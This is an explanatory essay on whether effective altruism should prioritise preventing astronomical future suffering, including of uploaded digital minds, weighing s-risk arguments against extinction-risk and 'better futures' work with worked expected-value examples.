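# Should effective altruism give priority to preventing suffering in the far future, including by deleting uploaded minds?

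## The question and the ideas it depends on

Effective altruism is the project, and the movement around it, of using evidence and reasoning to find how to do the most good with limited resources. Its members disagree about which uses of those resources do the most good. A donor with $30,000, for example, could relieve suffering that is happening now. According to *How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, some charities can save a child's life with a $3,000 donation, so the donor could expect to save about ten children. The donor could instead fund work that lowers the risk of human extinction, or attempts to prevent suffering in populations that do not exist yet, including conscious minds running on computers, which an owner might copy, confine and hurt at very little cost.

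Some effective altruists think preventing suffering in the far future should take priority over other causes. The beings this would protect may never exist, so it has no record of lives saved. Supporters answer that so much suffering could be at stake, and so few people are working to prevent it, that slightly reducing the risk might outweigh anything a donor could do elsewhere. Judging that claim requires a way to compare very different causes and careful thought about what a mind on a computer would be.

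### Comparing causes

Effective altruists usually compare problems by three tests. Scale, or importance, is how large a problem is. Neglectedness is how few resources it gets. Tractability is how much of it extra work would solve. Holden Karnofsky developed the framework around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, which later became the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, according to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, an entry in the movement's online reference work. In late 2014 Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out the quantitative version that 80,000 Hours adopted. It turns each test into a ratio, which the EA Forum sets out along these lines:

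- scale = good done ÷ % of the problem solved
- tractability = % of the problem solved ÷ % increase in resources
- neglectedness = % increase in resources ÷ extra dollars

Multiplying the three factors cancels both percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar, which is what the donor wants to know. Here is the arithmetic for two invented problems, with good measured in arbitrary units.

| | Problem A | Problem B |
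|---|---|---|
| Good done by solving 1% of the problem | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Share of the problem that 1% more resources would solve | 0.1% | 0.0001% |
| Cost of adding 1% to resources | $100,000 | $10,000 |
| Good done per extra dollar | 0.01 | 0.01 |

Suppose a donor estimates that Problem B is 100 times larger than Problem A and ten times more neglected, but a thousand times harder to make progress on. By these estimates, a dollar does the same good on either problem. If the donor has overestimated B's tractability by a factor of ten, a dollar does ten times as much good on A. For causes in the far future, tractability tends to be the estimate with the least evidence.

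Real causes differ by factors this large. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* used spending figures, now some years old, of about $300 billion a year for global health and under $100 million for tackling factory farming. It scored each test on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points meant a tenfold difference, to keep such gaps manageable. Caspar Oesterheld, in a 2017 note in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* list, observed that multiplying the three tests together gives expected value under idealised definitions, but that people mostly treat them as rules of thumb.

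Expected value is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A grant with a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving 20,000 lives, and otherwise no effect, has an expected value of 20 lives. That is twice what the donor could expect from the child-health charities, though the grant would almost certainly save nobody. The rule is harder to defend when the stakes are enormous and the probability is tiny or unknown. In the 17th century Blaise Pascal considered the argument that hell is so bad that one should obey religious commands however unlikely it is that God exists. Daniel (2017), in *S-risks*, an introductory talk at an effective altruism conference, argued that worries about far-future suffering are different because they rest on scientific theories and general knowledge of the world rather than on one arbitrarily chosen scripture. This answers the charge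 of arbitrariness but does not supply the probability needed to calculate an expected value.

Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority, or, in its strong form, the most important one. To illustrate the moral claim, 80,000 Hours gives the example of leaving broken glass in a forest, which is wrong if a child will soon cut a foot on it and seems no less wrong if the child comes along in a hundred years. The number of future people could also be very large, since at one generation per century, another 100 million years would bring a million generations. DiGiovanni, in *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, separates the moral claim from the empirical claim that people today can predictably make those later lives better. Critics of the empirical claim point to cluelessness, the inability to tell whether an act's long-run effects are good or bad on balance.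 One reply is to look for lock-in, a state of the world that lasts for a very long time. If the world may soon enter one of two such states, and one is far worse, a donor has to predict only which one the world will enter over the next few decades. DiGiovanni grants that telling the worse state from the better one may still be very hard.

### Minds that run on computers

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware. If it is conscious, it can fare well or badly. An uploaded mind, also called a whole brain emulation or "em", is a digital mind copied from a particular brain. To make one, technicians would scan the brain in enough detail to record the structure that its thinking depends on, then use the scan to build a computer model of how that brain works. They would then run the model, probably with a simulated body and surroundings. If the model were accurate enough, it would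 remember the person's life and react as the person would. No uploaded human mind exists today, though Daniel noted that researchers have drawn up a roadmap with milestones and remaining uncertainties.

A running model of this kind consists of a file that records its present state and a program that updates that state step by step. Most of the debate arises from four things this makes possible. Whoever holds the file can copy the mind at no cost beyond the hardware the copy runs on. They can pause the mind by halting the updates, and it would not notice the gap. They can run it on faster hardware, where it would live through more experience per hour of outside time. They can also store it and restart it decades later, perhaps after everyone who promised to treat it well has died. A well-meaning holder could use the same abilities for the mind's benefit, for instance to restore it from a backup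 after an accident.

Daniel's illustration came from the television series *Black Mirror*. An operator, Matt, wants an uploaded woman, Greta, to run her owner's smart home from inside a small egg-shaped device. When she refuses, Matt speeds up her time, and she endures many months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. If that meant six months in five seconds, the device would run her about three million times faster than ordinary life. Matt wants her to obey and has no interest in her suffering for its own sake, but inflicting it takes him almost no effort.

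Other digital minds might suffer too, and most of the scenarios in this literature do not require uploads. Tomasik's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011) described simulations of evolution containing huge numbers of animals that die soon after birth. It also described "suffering subroutines", component programs so similar to the brain's pain processes that they might feel pain. Artificial intelligence systems that are not modelled on a particular brain might also suffer. There are better grounds for expecting human-like pain in an accurate model of a human brain than in a program with an unfamiliar design, although DiGiovanni points out that the capacity of any digital mind to suffer is philosophically controversial. Unlike the others, uploads also raise a personal question, because the person being copied may care beforehand what happens to the copy. Rules about who may keep or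 run a brain scan could protect uploaded minds but not simulated animals.

### Simulated hells, s-risks and extinction

A simulated hell is a computation that holds conscious minds in extreme suffering, on purpose or through neglect. Greta's confinement would be one, with a single inmate. An s-risk, short for suffering risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond all that has occurred on Earth so far. Greta's case is much too small to qualify, as Daniel said himself, but a very large population of uploads in her position could. An s-risk doesn't have to involve a simulated hell. Tomasik also worried that people might settle other planets and fill them with wild animals whose lives are mostly misery.

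The current text of *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), written by David Althaus and Lukas Gloor for the Center on Long-Term Risk, uses a different definition. It compares the suffering with the future suffering that people can expect to influence, not with Earth's past suffering. A catastrophe might cause more suffering than has occurred in all of Earth's history and still not meet this definition, if far more suffering were coming regardless.

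Longtermists have focused mostly on existential risk, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2002 as the risk of an outcome that would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. 80,000 Hours explains the concern by comparing a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, after which civilisation recovers, with one that kills everybody. The second is about 1% worse if we count only people now alive, but enormously worse if we also count everyone who might have lived afterwards.

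Extinction leaves nobody to enjoy the future or suffer in it. An s-risk is a danger in a future that still contains minds, whether they are humans, human descendants or machines. Daniel compared the two by scope (how many individuals an outcome affects) and severity (how bad it is for each of them). Extinction affects all future generations and takes away everything valuable. The outcomes with the greatest scope and severity could affect sentient life across the universe, and they add something terrible as well as removing what is good.

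Daniel presented s-risks as a subclass of existential risk, but the fit is imperfect. In an essay for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Althaus and Gloor imagine a future with 10^35 happy individuals, in which some event creates 10^25 unhappy ones. The unhappy make up only one in ten billion of the total, so humanity has arguably fulfilled its potential, but they outnumber the people alive today by about a million billion to one. Althaus and Gloor class this as an s-risk but not an existential risk. How bad such a future is depends on how much suffering counts against happiness.

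The remedies for extinction and for future suffering also differ. Disaster shelters may help humanity survive, but to a first approximation they do not change what kind of future the survivors build. Daniel's toy example of the reverse was a superintelligent machine that shuts down by default after 1,000 years. The shutdown would hardly lower the risk of extinction, but it would end any suffering the machine was causing.

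In the same talk, Daniel argued that the worst risks do not necessarily come first, because scope and severity leave out how probable a risk is, how much anyone can do about it and how many people are already trying. People who work on s-risks disagree about how probable they are. Daniel thought s-risks not much less likely than extinction caused by artificial intelligence, while DiGiovanni writes that the worst of them seem much less likely than human extinction.

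### A short history of the idea

Iain Banks's novel *Surface Detail* (2010), an early fictional treatment of digital suffering, features a war over virtual hells built to punish the dead. Brian Tomasik, an essayist who gives priority to reducing suffering, first wrote his essay on space colonisation in December 2011 and revised it until 2019. He estimated a roughly 70% chance that colonising space would cause more suffering than it prevented, not counting happiness.

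The essay includes a small expected-value calculation. Suppose that alien colonisation of this region of the universe would cause 1 unit of suffering. Colonisation from Earth would cause 0.5 units if humane values kept guiding it and 1 unit if they did not, with a 50% chance of each. Its expected suffering is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75. Humans would therefore reduce expected suffering by staying at home unless the chance that aliens would colonise the region instead exceeds 75%, which Tomasik found hard to believe. Every input is a guess, and he said that other inputs could reverse the answer.

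He favoured bargaining with people who want to colonise space over trying to stop them. He reasoned that they will hold much of the power, so fighting them would offer only a tiny chance of complete victory, while a bargain would offer a good chance of real safeguards. Althaus and Gloor later took the same position, urging people worried about suffering to complement efforts to ensure human survival instead of opposing them.

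The Foundational Research Institute, which grew up around these essays, began in July 2013, according to EA Forum's *Center on Long-Term Risk*. In a 2016 essay, Althaus and Gloor credited Tomasik with essentially coining the term for suffering risks, and Daniel's talk brought it to a wider audience in the movement a year later. In March 2020 the institute became the Center on Long-Term Risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk (2020) explained that its staff kept "suffering" out of the new name because academics and other outsiders tended to associate the word with direct charity and activism on present-day causes. Tobias Baumann and Magnus Vinding founded a second organisation the same year, according to EA Forum's *Center for Reducing Suffering*.

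The two organisations have moved towards different subjects. The older one, the Center on Long-Term Risk, now says in *About us* that its goal is to address worst-case risks from advanced AI, and it studies harmful propensities in AI systems and failures of cooperation between them. The younger one, the Center for Reducing Suffering, still names s-risks as its top priority, and in *Essay contest* it invites work on how the governance of space might affect future suffering.

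### Where people disagree

DiGiovanni's case for s-risk work has three premises: that altruists should focus on influencing the long-term future, that reducing intense suffering is among the top priorities there, and that the best way to reduce it is to avert the worst plausible outcomes. A donor who accepts all three will put far-future suffering first. One who accepts longtermism but expects the future to be good overall has reason to protect humanity's survival or improve the future in some other way. A donor who doubts that anyone can influence events so far ahead will prefer to help people and animals suffering now.

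A narrower proposal, from a forum thread, addresses only the danger to uploaded minds. It is secure deletion, which means destroying every copy of the data needed to run a mind, so that nobody can restore and torture it.

All these positions depend on disputed questions of fact and value. People disagree about whether digital minds that can suffer will exist, how many there will be, and whether anyone would have a reason to make them suffer. They also disagree about how much happiness, if any, can make up for extreme suffering. People who agree on all this may still doubt that work done today can change the outcome, or that deletion would protect uploaded minds better than laws and technical safeguards would. The donor needs at least a rough answer to each of these questions before an estimate of good done per dollar is of much use.

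## The case for putting far-future suffering first

No s-risk has ever come about, so people who want to put far-future suffering first have to argue partly from precedent, often factory farming. According to DiGiovanni, people have killed at least 10 billion land animals a year for meat since 1970, and the annual total reached about 70 billion by 2020, or roughly nine for every person alive. Over the same decades, human life improved by many measures.

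Hardly anyone who sold or ate meat from factory farms wanted the animals to suffer. Baumann (2018) explains in *A typology of s-risks* that the cheapest way to meet demand happened to involve miserable conditions. A society can therefore grow richer and treat its own members better while causing far more suffering to beings who have no say in it. Baumann (2020) suggests in *Arguments for and against a focus on s-risks* that the rapid growth of factory farming could be a "blueprint" for catastrophes involving artificial minds.

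He does not count factory farming itself as an s-risk, because an s-risk would have to involve several orders of magnitude more suffering than exists today. If that means a thousand times as much, measured by the number of animals killed, the threshold would be about 70 trillion a year. It is hard to see how farms could hold so many, but a company with enough computers could reach a number like that by copying a file, if the program in it were conscious.

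Factory farming is a limited precedent because it is a single case, and Baumann thinks it quite possible that cultured meat will make it obsolete within a century, though he still finds it a bad sign that the practice ever arose. More importantly, farmers took on animals that could already feel pain, whereas the designers of a digital mind might be able to leave pain out. DiGiovanni grants that if this turns out to be very easy, forced digital labour is unlikely to cause an s-risk by default. Baumann suggests it might be hard, because animals evolved to feel pain, which may mean that learning systems learn more efficiently with negative signals as well as rewards. Nobody knows whether such signals would amount to suffering.

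### Three ways it could happen

Baumann classifies s-risks by their cause. An incidental s-risk is a side effect, where the people or machines responsible either don't care about the suffering or would prefer to avoid it but won't make the sacrifices needed. A firm might run billions of digital workers under whatever conditions made them most productive. Scientists might run simulations containing many minds that can suffer. Baumann also worries that the violent games companies sell, which are harmless while the victims are fictional, might one day have characters who really feel what happens to them.

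In an agential s-risk, somebody means to cause harm, out of sadism, hatred of another group, or a desire for revenge, or to carry out a threat. A digital example would be a dictator who keeps copies of his opponents' minds and punishes them for centuries. Matt confined Greta, an upload, to make her obey, and he meant it to hurt, so his treatment of her would arguably be another example if it were repeated on a vast scale.

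A natural s-risk happens without the involvement of any powerful agent. Baumann's example is wild animals living short, painful lives on many planets. Natural s-risks have no good digital example, because somebody has to build and run the computers. A simulated jungle of suffering animals comes closest, but it would count as incidental, just as Baumann classes real wildlife that humans spread to other planets. He worries least about natural s-risks, since astronomers have found no sign of life elsewhere and he sees little reason to expect a new natural source of suffering on that scale.

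Tomasik doubts that space travel would reduce total suffering, even if every planet within reach had suffering animals and humanity were committed to rescuing them. Life on a planet's surface captures a tiny fraction of its star's energy. A civilisation that harnessed more of that energy could run vastly more minds than the planets ever held, so total suffering would rise unless it were extremely rare among those minds. His argument relies on the civilisation using the energy for computation and on the computations being conscious, and both are uncertain.

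### What fails if a premise is false

These scenarios show how an s-risk could arise. To argue that preventing s-risks should be a priority, DiGiovanni and Baumann rely on the same three premises, each of which rules out a different alternative: longtermism, a priority on preventing intense suffering, and a focus on the worst plausible outcomes.

Without longtermism, a donor who cares above all about suffering should help those who are suffering now. One way to reject longtermism is to doubt that anyone can predictably help future beings. Baumann describes an argument for this doubt that goes beyond the usual difficulty of predicting the effects of our actions. Suppose a million times as many people will live after us as are alive today. The stakes are then a million times larger, but our share of the decisions that determine the outcome may be a million times smaller, so the two cancel out.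 He replies that we may be in an unusual position, because we can influence our successors and they can't influence us. As a compromise, he suggests trying to improve civilisation one or two centuries from now and hoping that the benefits last.

The second premise has moral and practical grounds. Vinding makes a strong version of the moral case in *The Principle of Sympathy for Intense Suffering*. In his example, two children must either both ride a roller coaster or both stay off it. One would love the ride, the other would find it very unpleasant, and both will be fine if they don't go. Vinding thinks common sense favours staying off, and that many people would say the same however many eager children we added. If we won't impose an unpleasant ride on one child for the sake of other children's fun, he argues, we have much less justification for imposing extreme suffering for the sake of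 extreme pleasure. He concludes that our first priority should be to prevent suffering so bad that the sufferer thinks nothing could make up for it.

Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, raises a similar concern based on consent. It seems right to speed to hospital with a badly injured passenger, even though this puts pedestrians at slightly greater risk, but not to speed just to intensify somebody's pleasure. By the same reasoning, it is wrong to expose future beings to a risk of extreme suffering so that others can enjoy a benefit that relieves nothing bad. Knutsson would generally limit efforts against extinction to those that don't also raise the risk of severe, large-scale suffering. The comparison with speeding for pleasure fits the creation of extra happy people better than the prevention of a catastrophe, which would also spare living people from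 harm.

People who hold neither view can still accept the second premise on practical grounds. In their Center on Long-Term Risk essay, Althaus and Gloor compare work against extinction to buying lottery tickets over possible futures. Some tickets win a utopia, some win great happiness mixed with serious suffering, and some win suffering on an unprecedented scale. For a donor who expects 100 units of happiness for every unit of suffering, more tickets are worth buying if 10 units of happiness make up for one of suffering, but not if it takes 1,000. Althaus and Gloor accept that the future probably holds more happiness than suffering when the extremes of each count equally. But they think nobody has anything like the evidence needed to support a ratio of a million to one, which some prominent effective altruists had privately estimated.

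A longtermist who rejects the second premise will usually work on survival or on making the future flourish. Baumann notes that someone who gives suffering no special weight could still make preventing it the priority if a large-scale moral catastrophe looked likely.

Baumann explains the third premise with three possible futures. In the first, technology and better morals have ended severe suffering. In the second, suffering continues at about today's level, with factory farms or something like them still running. In the third, an s-risk comes about. With invented numbers, the painless future might contain 0 units of suffering, the continuing future 1 and the catastrophe 1,000. A donor who turns a 1% chance of the continuing future into a 1% chance of the painless one then prevents 0.01 units of expected suffering, while one who turns a 1% chance of the catastrophe into a 1% chance of the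 continuing future prevents 9.99. Trying to prevent the catastrophe therefore does more good unless the second shift is about a thousand times harder to bring about.

The catastrophe may be much less likely than 1%. If its probability is one in 100,000, removing it prevents only about 0.01 units, no more than a one-point improvement in ordinary futures would. Baumann finds it hard to argue that s-risks are improbable enough to offset the difference in scale. But he also says there is "a fine line" between taking expected values seriously and falling for Pascal's kind of reasoning, and his analysis supports a moderate rather than exclusive focus on worst cases.

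DiGiovanni adds a condition that the three-futures model leaves out. A fairly small set of causes must account for much of the expected suffering, and people today must have some influence over them. He compares this to mental illness, where someone who finds no common root cause may have to treat many illnesses separately. If future suffering is like that, there may be no single event to prevent. If, in addition, the worst futures are not much worse than ordinary ones, a donor would do better to work on ending the kinds of suffering that already exist. He gives another reason to leave those kinds to later generations, who may have both the means and the will to end them anyway. He is less sure they will do so for wild animals.

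### The argument from moral uncertainty

Many donors aren't sure which moral view is right, and some supporters of s-risk work think this uncertainty favours their cause. Some people want the future to contain as many happy lives as possible, and others want achievement, justice or the survival of humanity, but almost all of them agree that vast numbers of beings in agony would be terrible. DiGiovanni therefore suggests that s-risk work could be a donor's best option even if it isn't the top priority on the moral view they find most plausible, because it does well on so many views.

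Virtually all views can agree that reducing s-risks is valuable "if all else is equal", as *Addressing challenges for s-risk reduction*, a post on the EA Forum, puts it. But this agreement doesn't settle whether a donor should put s-risks first, because a dollar spent on them can't also go to a pandemic laboratory or a child-health charity. Baumann himself remarks that other goals are arguably just as uncontroversial as avoiding suffering.

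Suppose a donor gives 30% credence to a suffering-focused view and 70% to a view on which creating happy lives matters as much as preventing miserable ones. The scores below are invented and assume that the two views can be scored on the same scale, which philosophers dispute.

| | Score on the suffering-focused view (30%) | Score on the other view (70%) | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work on s-risks | +10 | +2 | 4.4 |
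| Work on survival | −2 | +10 | 6.4 |

S-risk work is the only option with a positive score on both views, so a donor who mainly wants to avoid doing harm by either standard would choose it, while one who goes by the weighted score would choose survival work. If survival work scored only 5 on the second view, its weighted score would fall to 2.9, below that of s-risk work. The result depends on how strongly each view favours its preferred cause, which can't be inferred from agreement that suffering is bad.

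Althaus and Gloor use a different method, in which the donor imagines a parliament where each moral view has seats in proportion to its credibility. They argue that reducing suffering should get many votes and that "significant resources" should go to s-risks. This fits the widespread agreement well, because the other members have no reason to object to s-risk work as such. If suffering-focused members held 30% of the seats, they could bargain for a share of the budget, but this wouldn't give s-risk work priority over other causes.

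Moral uncertainty can also count in favour of survival. If humanity lasts, people will have time to work out which moral view is right and act on it, whereas extinction permanently closes off that option. DiGiovanni answers that the futures with s-risks tend to be ones where people with ordinary human values have lost control, so survival alone would not let them put things right. Settlers scattered across astronomical distances might also be unable to coordinate. Tomasik doubts that the people in charge would choose well even if they could. He expects that most of them would use a huge new supply of computing power to run more minds, some of which might suffer terribly. Brauner and Grosse-Holz (2018), in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, also consider this option value small, but they defend work against extinction on other grounds, so these replies remove only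 one of the arguments for survival.

If s-risk work were unusually cheap or effective, the next dollar might do the most good there. That could make it a priority even for people who agree that s-risks are worth reducing but think the work is less important in principle.

### Whether the worst is easier to avert than the best is to build

Althaus and Gloor think that preventing vast suffering may be easier than creating vast happiness. They compare creating vast happiness without vast suffering to hitting a bull's-eye, because it takes a great deal of control over how the future turns out. Avoiding a whole class of terrible outcomes could take less control. If a utopia required ten separate things to go right, each with a 90% chance, the chance of all ten would be about 35%. But if a disaster requires several things to go wrong, preventing any one of them is enough to stop it. For example,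 a dictator can punish uploaded opponents only if he has the technology to run them, a secure hold on power and a wish for revenge.

DiGiovanni makes a similar point about artificial intelligence. Many researchers think alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what their users intend, is extremely difficult. But preventing the s-risks that AI might cause could require only a partial solution, such as steering systems away from a few especially dangerous preferences. He adds that s-risks caused by cruel people may be even easier to prevent, because people are easier to predict than an unfamiliar machine. This justifies a donor's money, however, only if other researchers would not have found the partial solutions anyway.

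The other reason for optimism is that few people work on s-risks, so the best opportunities are more likely to be still available. Althaus and Gloor wrote that the Center on Long-Term Risk was the only organisation with s-risks as its main focus. They think people avoid the subject partly because it is depressing, and because work against extinction also appeals to the wish to protect oneself and one's family. But counting only specialists can make the cause look more neglected than it is. DiGiovanni gives the example of reducing political polarisation, which may lower s-risks and which many people already work on for other reasons. Baumann adds that future generations may take up the problem themselves.

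There is also a tension within the case. Althaus and Gloor argue that s-risks are likely enough to matter because they could come about in many different ways, and only one of these has to happen. But the more routes there are, the less a donor achieves by blocking one of them. Suppose there are 20 independent routes to an s-risk, each with a 1% chance. The chance that at least one occurs is about 18%, which is high enough to worry about, but completely blocking one route lowers it only to about 17%.

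Supporters can avoid this problem if many of the routes share a cause, such as cruel people gaining power or a general lack of concern for digital minds. Weakening that cause would then lower the risk from all of those routes. DiGiovanni attached this condition to the third premise, but there is little evidence for it. Baumann warns that the examples in his typology might together account for only a small fraction of s-risks, and that the rest might come from developments nobody has thought of yet. If so, it is hard to tell whether these unforeseen risks share a cause with the ones he lists.

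DiGiovanni concludes that s-risks might be easier to reduce significantly than other long-term risks, "though this is unclear". Baumann acknowledges that reducing them could prove far less tractable than reducing suffering on smaller scales. He accepts moderate versions of the three premises and rejects the strong ones. He thinks further work on s-risks seems valuable, "but not orders of magnitude more valuable than other work", so the advantage he claims is much smaller than the thousandfold one in the example of the three futures.

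## The case for putting survival or a better future first

Baumann's modest conclusion is compatible with accepting that future suffering matters and still putting something else first. Some people who take this position work to keep humanity alive. Others expect humanity to survive and want to improve what happens afterwards. Both groups reason from the value a good future could contain.

### What extinction would cost

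In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) argued that utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, should prioritize safety over speed in settling the universe. With advanced enough technology, the part of the universe that people can reach could support a very large population living happy lives, so each year of delay loses a year of those lives. But reducing the chance of getting there can lose far more. Suppose a settled universe would stay habitable for a billion years. Arriving a year late would lose a billionth of the value, while lowering the chance of arriving at all by one percentage point would lose a hundredth, as much as a delay of ten million years.

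According to *Astronomical waste*, an EA Forum entry, later writers mostly use Bostrom's phrase for the loss caused by extinction. They argue that if future lives would be good on balance, extinction would prevent nearly all the value there could ever be, so even a small reduction in the risk is worth a great deal. Extinction is also the clearest case of lock-in, the reply to cluelessness that DiGiovanni credits to the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. A donor still has to assume that the survivors' future would be good.

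*How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry 2021) estimates the size of the loss, starting with a humanity that never leaves Earth. If 11 billion people live in each century and the species lasts another million years, the future holds about 100 trillion lives, a thousand times as many as have ever been lived. The Sun puts out about two billion times the power that sustains life on Earth, so settling the solar system might allow for 20 quintillion people per century. Over 2.5 billion years, that comes to around 10^27 lives.

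Newberry then added the galaxy, the rest of the reachable universe and the possibility of digital people, weighted each scenario by its probability, and got about 10^30 expected lives, most of them digital. Very pessimistic assumptions about space settlement still gave about 10^28. Newberry called the larger estimate speculative. It assumes that a "human-life-equivalent" will remain a meaningful unit however much our descendants change.

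According to Newberry, Bostrom estimated in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that the universe could hold at least 10^35 human lives within known physical limits, and at least 10^58 if people can exist digitally. These are estimates of possible lives rather than expected ones, but the digital figure is still hard to reconcile with an expected 10^30. For that expectation to be right, the chance of a future with at least 10^58 lives could be no more than one in 10^28, and nobody has evidence for a probability that low.

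Multiplying numbers of this size by a small reduction in risk still gives a huge number. In an example from the forum post *Reducing the nearterm risk of human extinction is not astronomically cost-effective?*, a dollar saves about 3 × 10^39 lives. The post's author suspects that people accept such conclusions partly because they defer to authority and make little use of detailed models and empirical evidence.

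A huge future population makes preventing s-risks more important too, so the size of the future doesn't determine whether ensuring survival or preventing suffering should come first.

A second argument for putting survival first doesn't count future lives. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, another forum post, points out that extinction would mean the premature deaths of 7.6 billion people, the world's population at the time. Cutting the risk by one in 10,000 would save 760,000 people in expectation. 80,000 Hours quotes a cost of $3,000 per child's life saved for some charities. At that rate, saving 760,000 people would cost about $2.3 billion, though they would be of all ages and so have fewer years left on average than the children. Work on s-risks has no comparable benefit for people alive today, except where it also makes war or tyranny less likely.

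Estimates differ on how much risk is left to reduce. Newberry cites the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a 17% chance of an existential catastrophe within a century, and a 2021 median forecast on the site Metaculus of a 1% chance of extinction by 2100. Part of the gap arises because an existential catastrophe, unlike extinction, can leave survivors.

### How 80,000 Hours ranks the problems

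The career advisers at 80,000 Hours put loss of control over AI, the use of AI to seize power, and engineered pandemics at the top of their list of problems. They rank s-risks lower, for two reasons given in their s-risk profile. First, they guess that outcomes worse than extinction, which is what people often mean by "s-risks", are "much lower" in likelihood than extinction itself. They suggest that there may be strong incentives to prevent such outcomes, since agents generally seek happiness and avoid suffering. They still think the future could well contain vastly more suffering than Earth has seen so far, because it could contain so many more individuals. Second, they know of fewer high-impact opportunities to work on s-risks than on their top problems.

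It also says the likelihood of s-risks is hard to know because so few people have studied it. It counted fewer than 50 people working explicitly on s-risks worldwide, against about 1,000 on aligning and controlling AI. One more person would add 2% to the first group and 0.1% to the second, which makes s-risks 20 times as neglected. If the two problems were equally tractable and an s-risk were exactly as bad as extinction, s-risk work would do more good unless s-risks were over 20 times less likely. If they were 100 times less likely, survival work would do five times as much good. S-risk work would still do more good in that case if an s-risk were more than five times as bad as extinction.

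80,000 Hours has changed its position without giving a new estimate. In 2022 it called s-risks a "potential highest priority area", according to the EA Forum's entry *S-risk*. Its *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) lists s-risks and the moral status of digital minds among the "emerging priorities", which the organisation considers more speculative for now but possibly critical as AI develops. It still lists s-risks under that heading in 2026, and its only profile of them dates from September 2022, so the guess about likelihood and the headcount may be out of date.

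80,000 Hours acknowledges that its ranking depends on contested judgements. It expects AI to transform the world soon, gives weight to all future generations, and accepts work whose effects are very uncertain. Someone who rejected these judgements would move factory farming and global health up the list. S-risks would presumably fall with the other speculative causes, so rejecting the judgements would do little to help the case for s-risk work.

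### Surviving now and choosing later

A donor who can't tell whether the future will be good may still favour survival for its option value, since our descendants could study digital minds for centuries before deciding whether to fill the galaxy with them. This works only if our descendants choose better than we would. According to Brauner and Grosse-Holz in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive*, they would need better values or better knowledge. They would also have to act on their conclusions against strong economic incentives, and coordinate well enough to stop any one group from going ahead alone. A little progress on each count wouldn't be enough if they still couldn't hold back.

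DiGiovanni replies that in futures with s-risks, people with ordinary human values have often lost control. An invented example shows why this reply is so damaging. Suppose there is a 50% chance that reflective people will control the future. Settling space would then be worth either +10 or −2, with equal chances. If these people can find out which before they start, they will stay home in the bad case and get 0 instead of −2. In the other 50% of cases, indifferent rulers will take over and settle space regardless, with a result worth −10.

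The option to reconsider raises the average value of the reflective half of the future from +4 to +5. The other half stays at −10, so the value of surviving rises only from −3 to −2.5. The option has no effect on the rulers who cause most of the harm. Brauner and Grosse-Holz accept this point. In their model, which used a 90% confidence interval of −0.9 to 0.9 for the future's value, option value came to 0.07.

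A defender of option value can answer that the aim should be to keep reflective people in charge as well as alive. In the example, raising their chance of control from 50% to 60% would add 1.5 units, three times the value of the option itself. Such work is better classed as improving the future than as preventing extinction, and MacAskill has made a general case for it.

### Improving the futures in which people survive

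*Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025), the first essay in a series from the research nonprofit Forethought, divides longtermist work into Surviving and Flourishing. Surviving (S) is the probability of avoiding a catastrophe this century that would leave the future with almost no value. Flourishing (F) is the expected value of the future if we avoid such a catastrophe, as a fraction of the best future we could feasibly reach. The value of the future is then roughly S × F. *The basic case for better futures* (MacAskill and Trammell, 2025) sets out this model in more detail.

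MacAskill thinks that the chance of survival is above 80% and that the future will probably be less than 10% as good as it could be. The first row of this table uses those two limits, the second uses another of his examples, and the third is invented.

| S | F | Gain from making survival certain | Gain from reaching the best feasible future if we survive | Second gain ÷ first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
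| 80% | 10% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 95% | 5% | 0.25% | 90.25% | 361 |
| 80% | 90% | 18% | 8% | 0.44 |

In the first case, raising F from 10% to 12.5% would do as much good as eliminating the risk to survival. MacAskill adds that a world that only narrowly avoids extinction is likely to be badly coordinated, so the futures that survival work saves may be worse than average. He also thinks Flourishing is more neglected than survival, because people who care only about themselves and their families already have reason to prevent a catastrophe.

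The low value of F depends on the best achievable future being extremely good. MacAskill describes a "common-sense utopia", a society much like ours but with plenty of everything and no glaring flaws, and thinks it might fall far short of the best we could achieve. Someone who thinks such a society would have most of what matters, and expects us to reach it, might put F at 90%. Survival would then have more room for improvement than F, as the third row shows.

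MacAskill's main doubt is about tractability. If Flourishing has 36 times the scale but is 36 times harder to improve, the advantage disappears even before considering neglectedness. He therefore claims only that the two kinds of work are "in the same ballpark" of priority. His candidates for useful work include preventing a few people from concentrating power in their own hands, giving advanced AI good values that it can reflect on, and improving decisions about space and the rights of digital beings. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) still described getting a clearer sense of next steps as a task for 2026 and beyond.

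His nearer goal is "viatopia", a state of society from which people could steer towards a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. He doesn't want anyone to commit to a detailed utopia now. In a viatopia, existential risk would be very low, many moral views could flourish, and people would make major decisions after careful reflection, so option value would be worth having.

Much of this would appeal to people who put future suffering first. Like them, MacAskill thinks survival is not enough, and several of his proposals would make it harder for a dictator to run a simulated hell. He counts s-risks as failures of Flourishing and says they could be the top priority, depending on a person's values and how tractable they think the problem is. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, he lists s-risks, AI welfare and space governance among the causes to which he would like the movement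 to give more people and money. He warns that the newer causes can't yet absorb as many people as AI safety.

The disagreement is over whether to prioritize improving futures that are already good, which is mostly what MacAskill's series is about. A donor who cares only about preventing suffering would see no gain in moving from a painless future worth 10% of the best to a painless one worth 100%. That donor would rather prevent futures that are worse than nothing, and F can be positive on average even when some possible futures are that bad.

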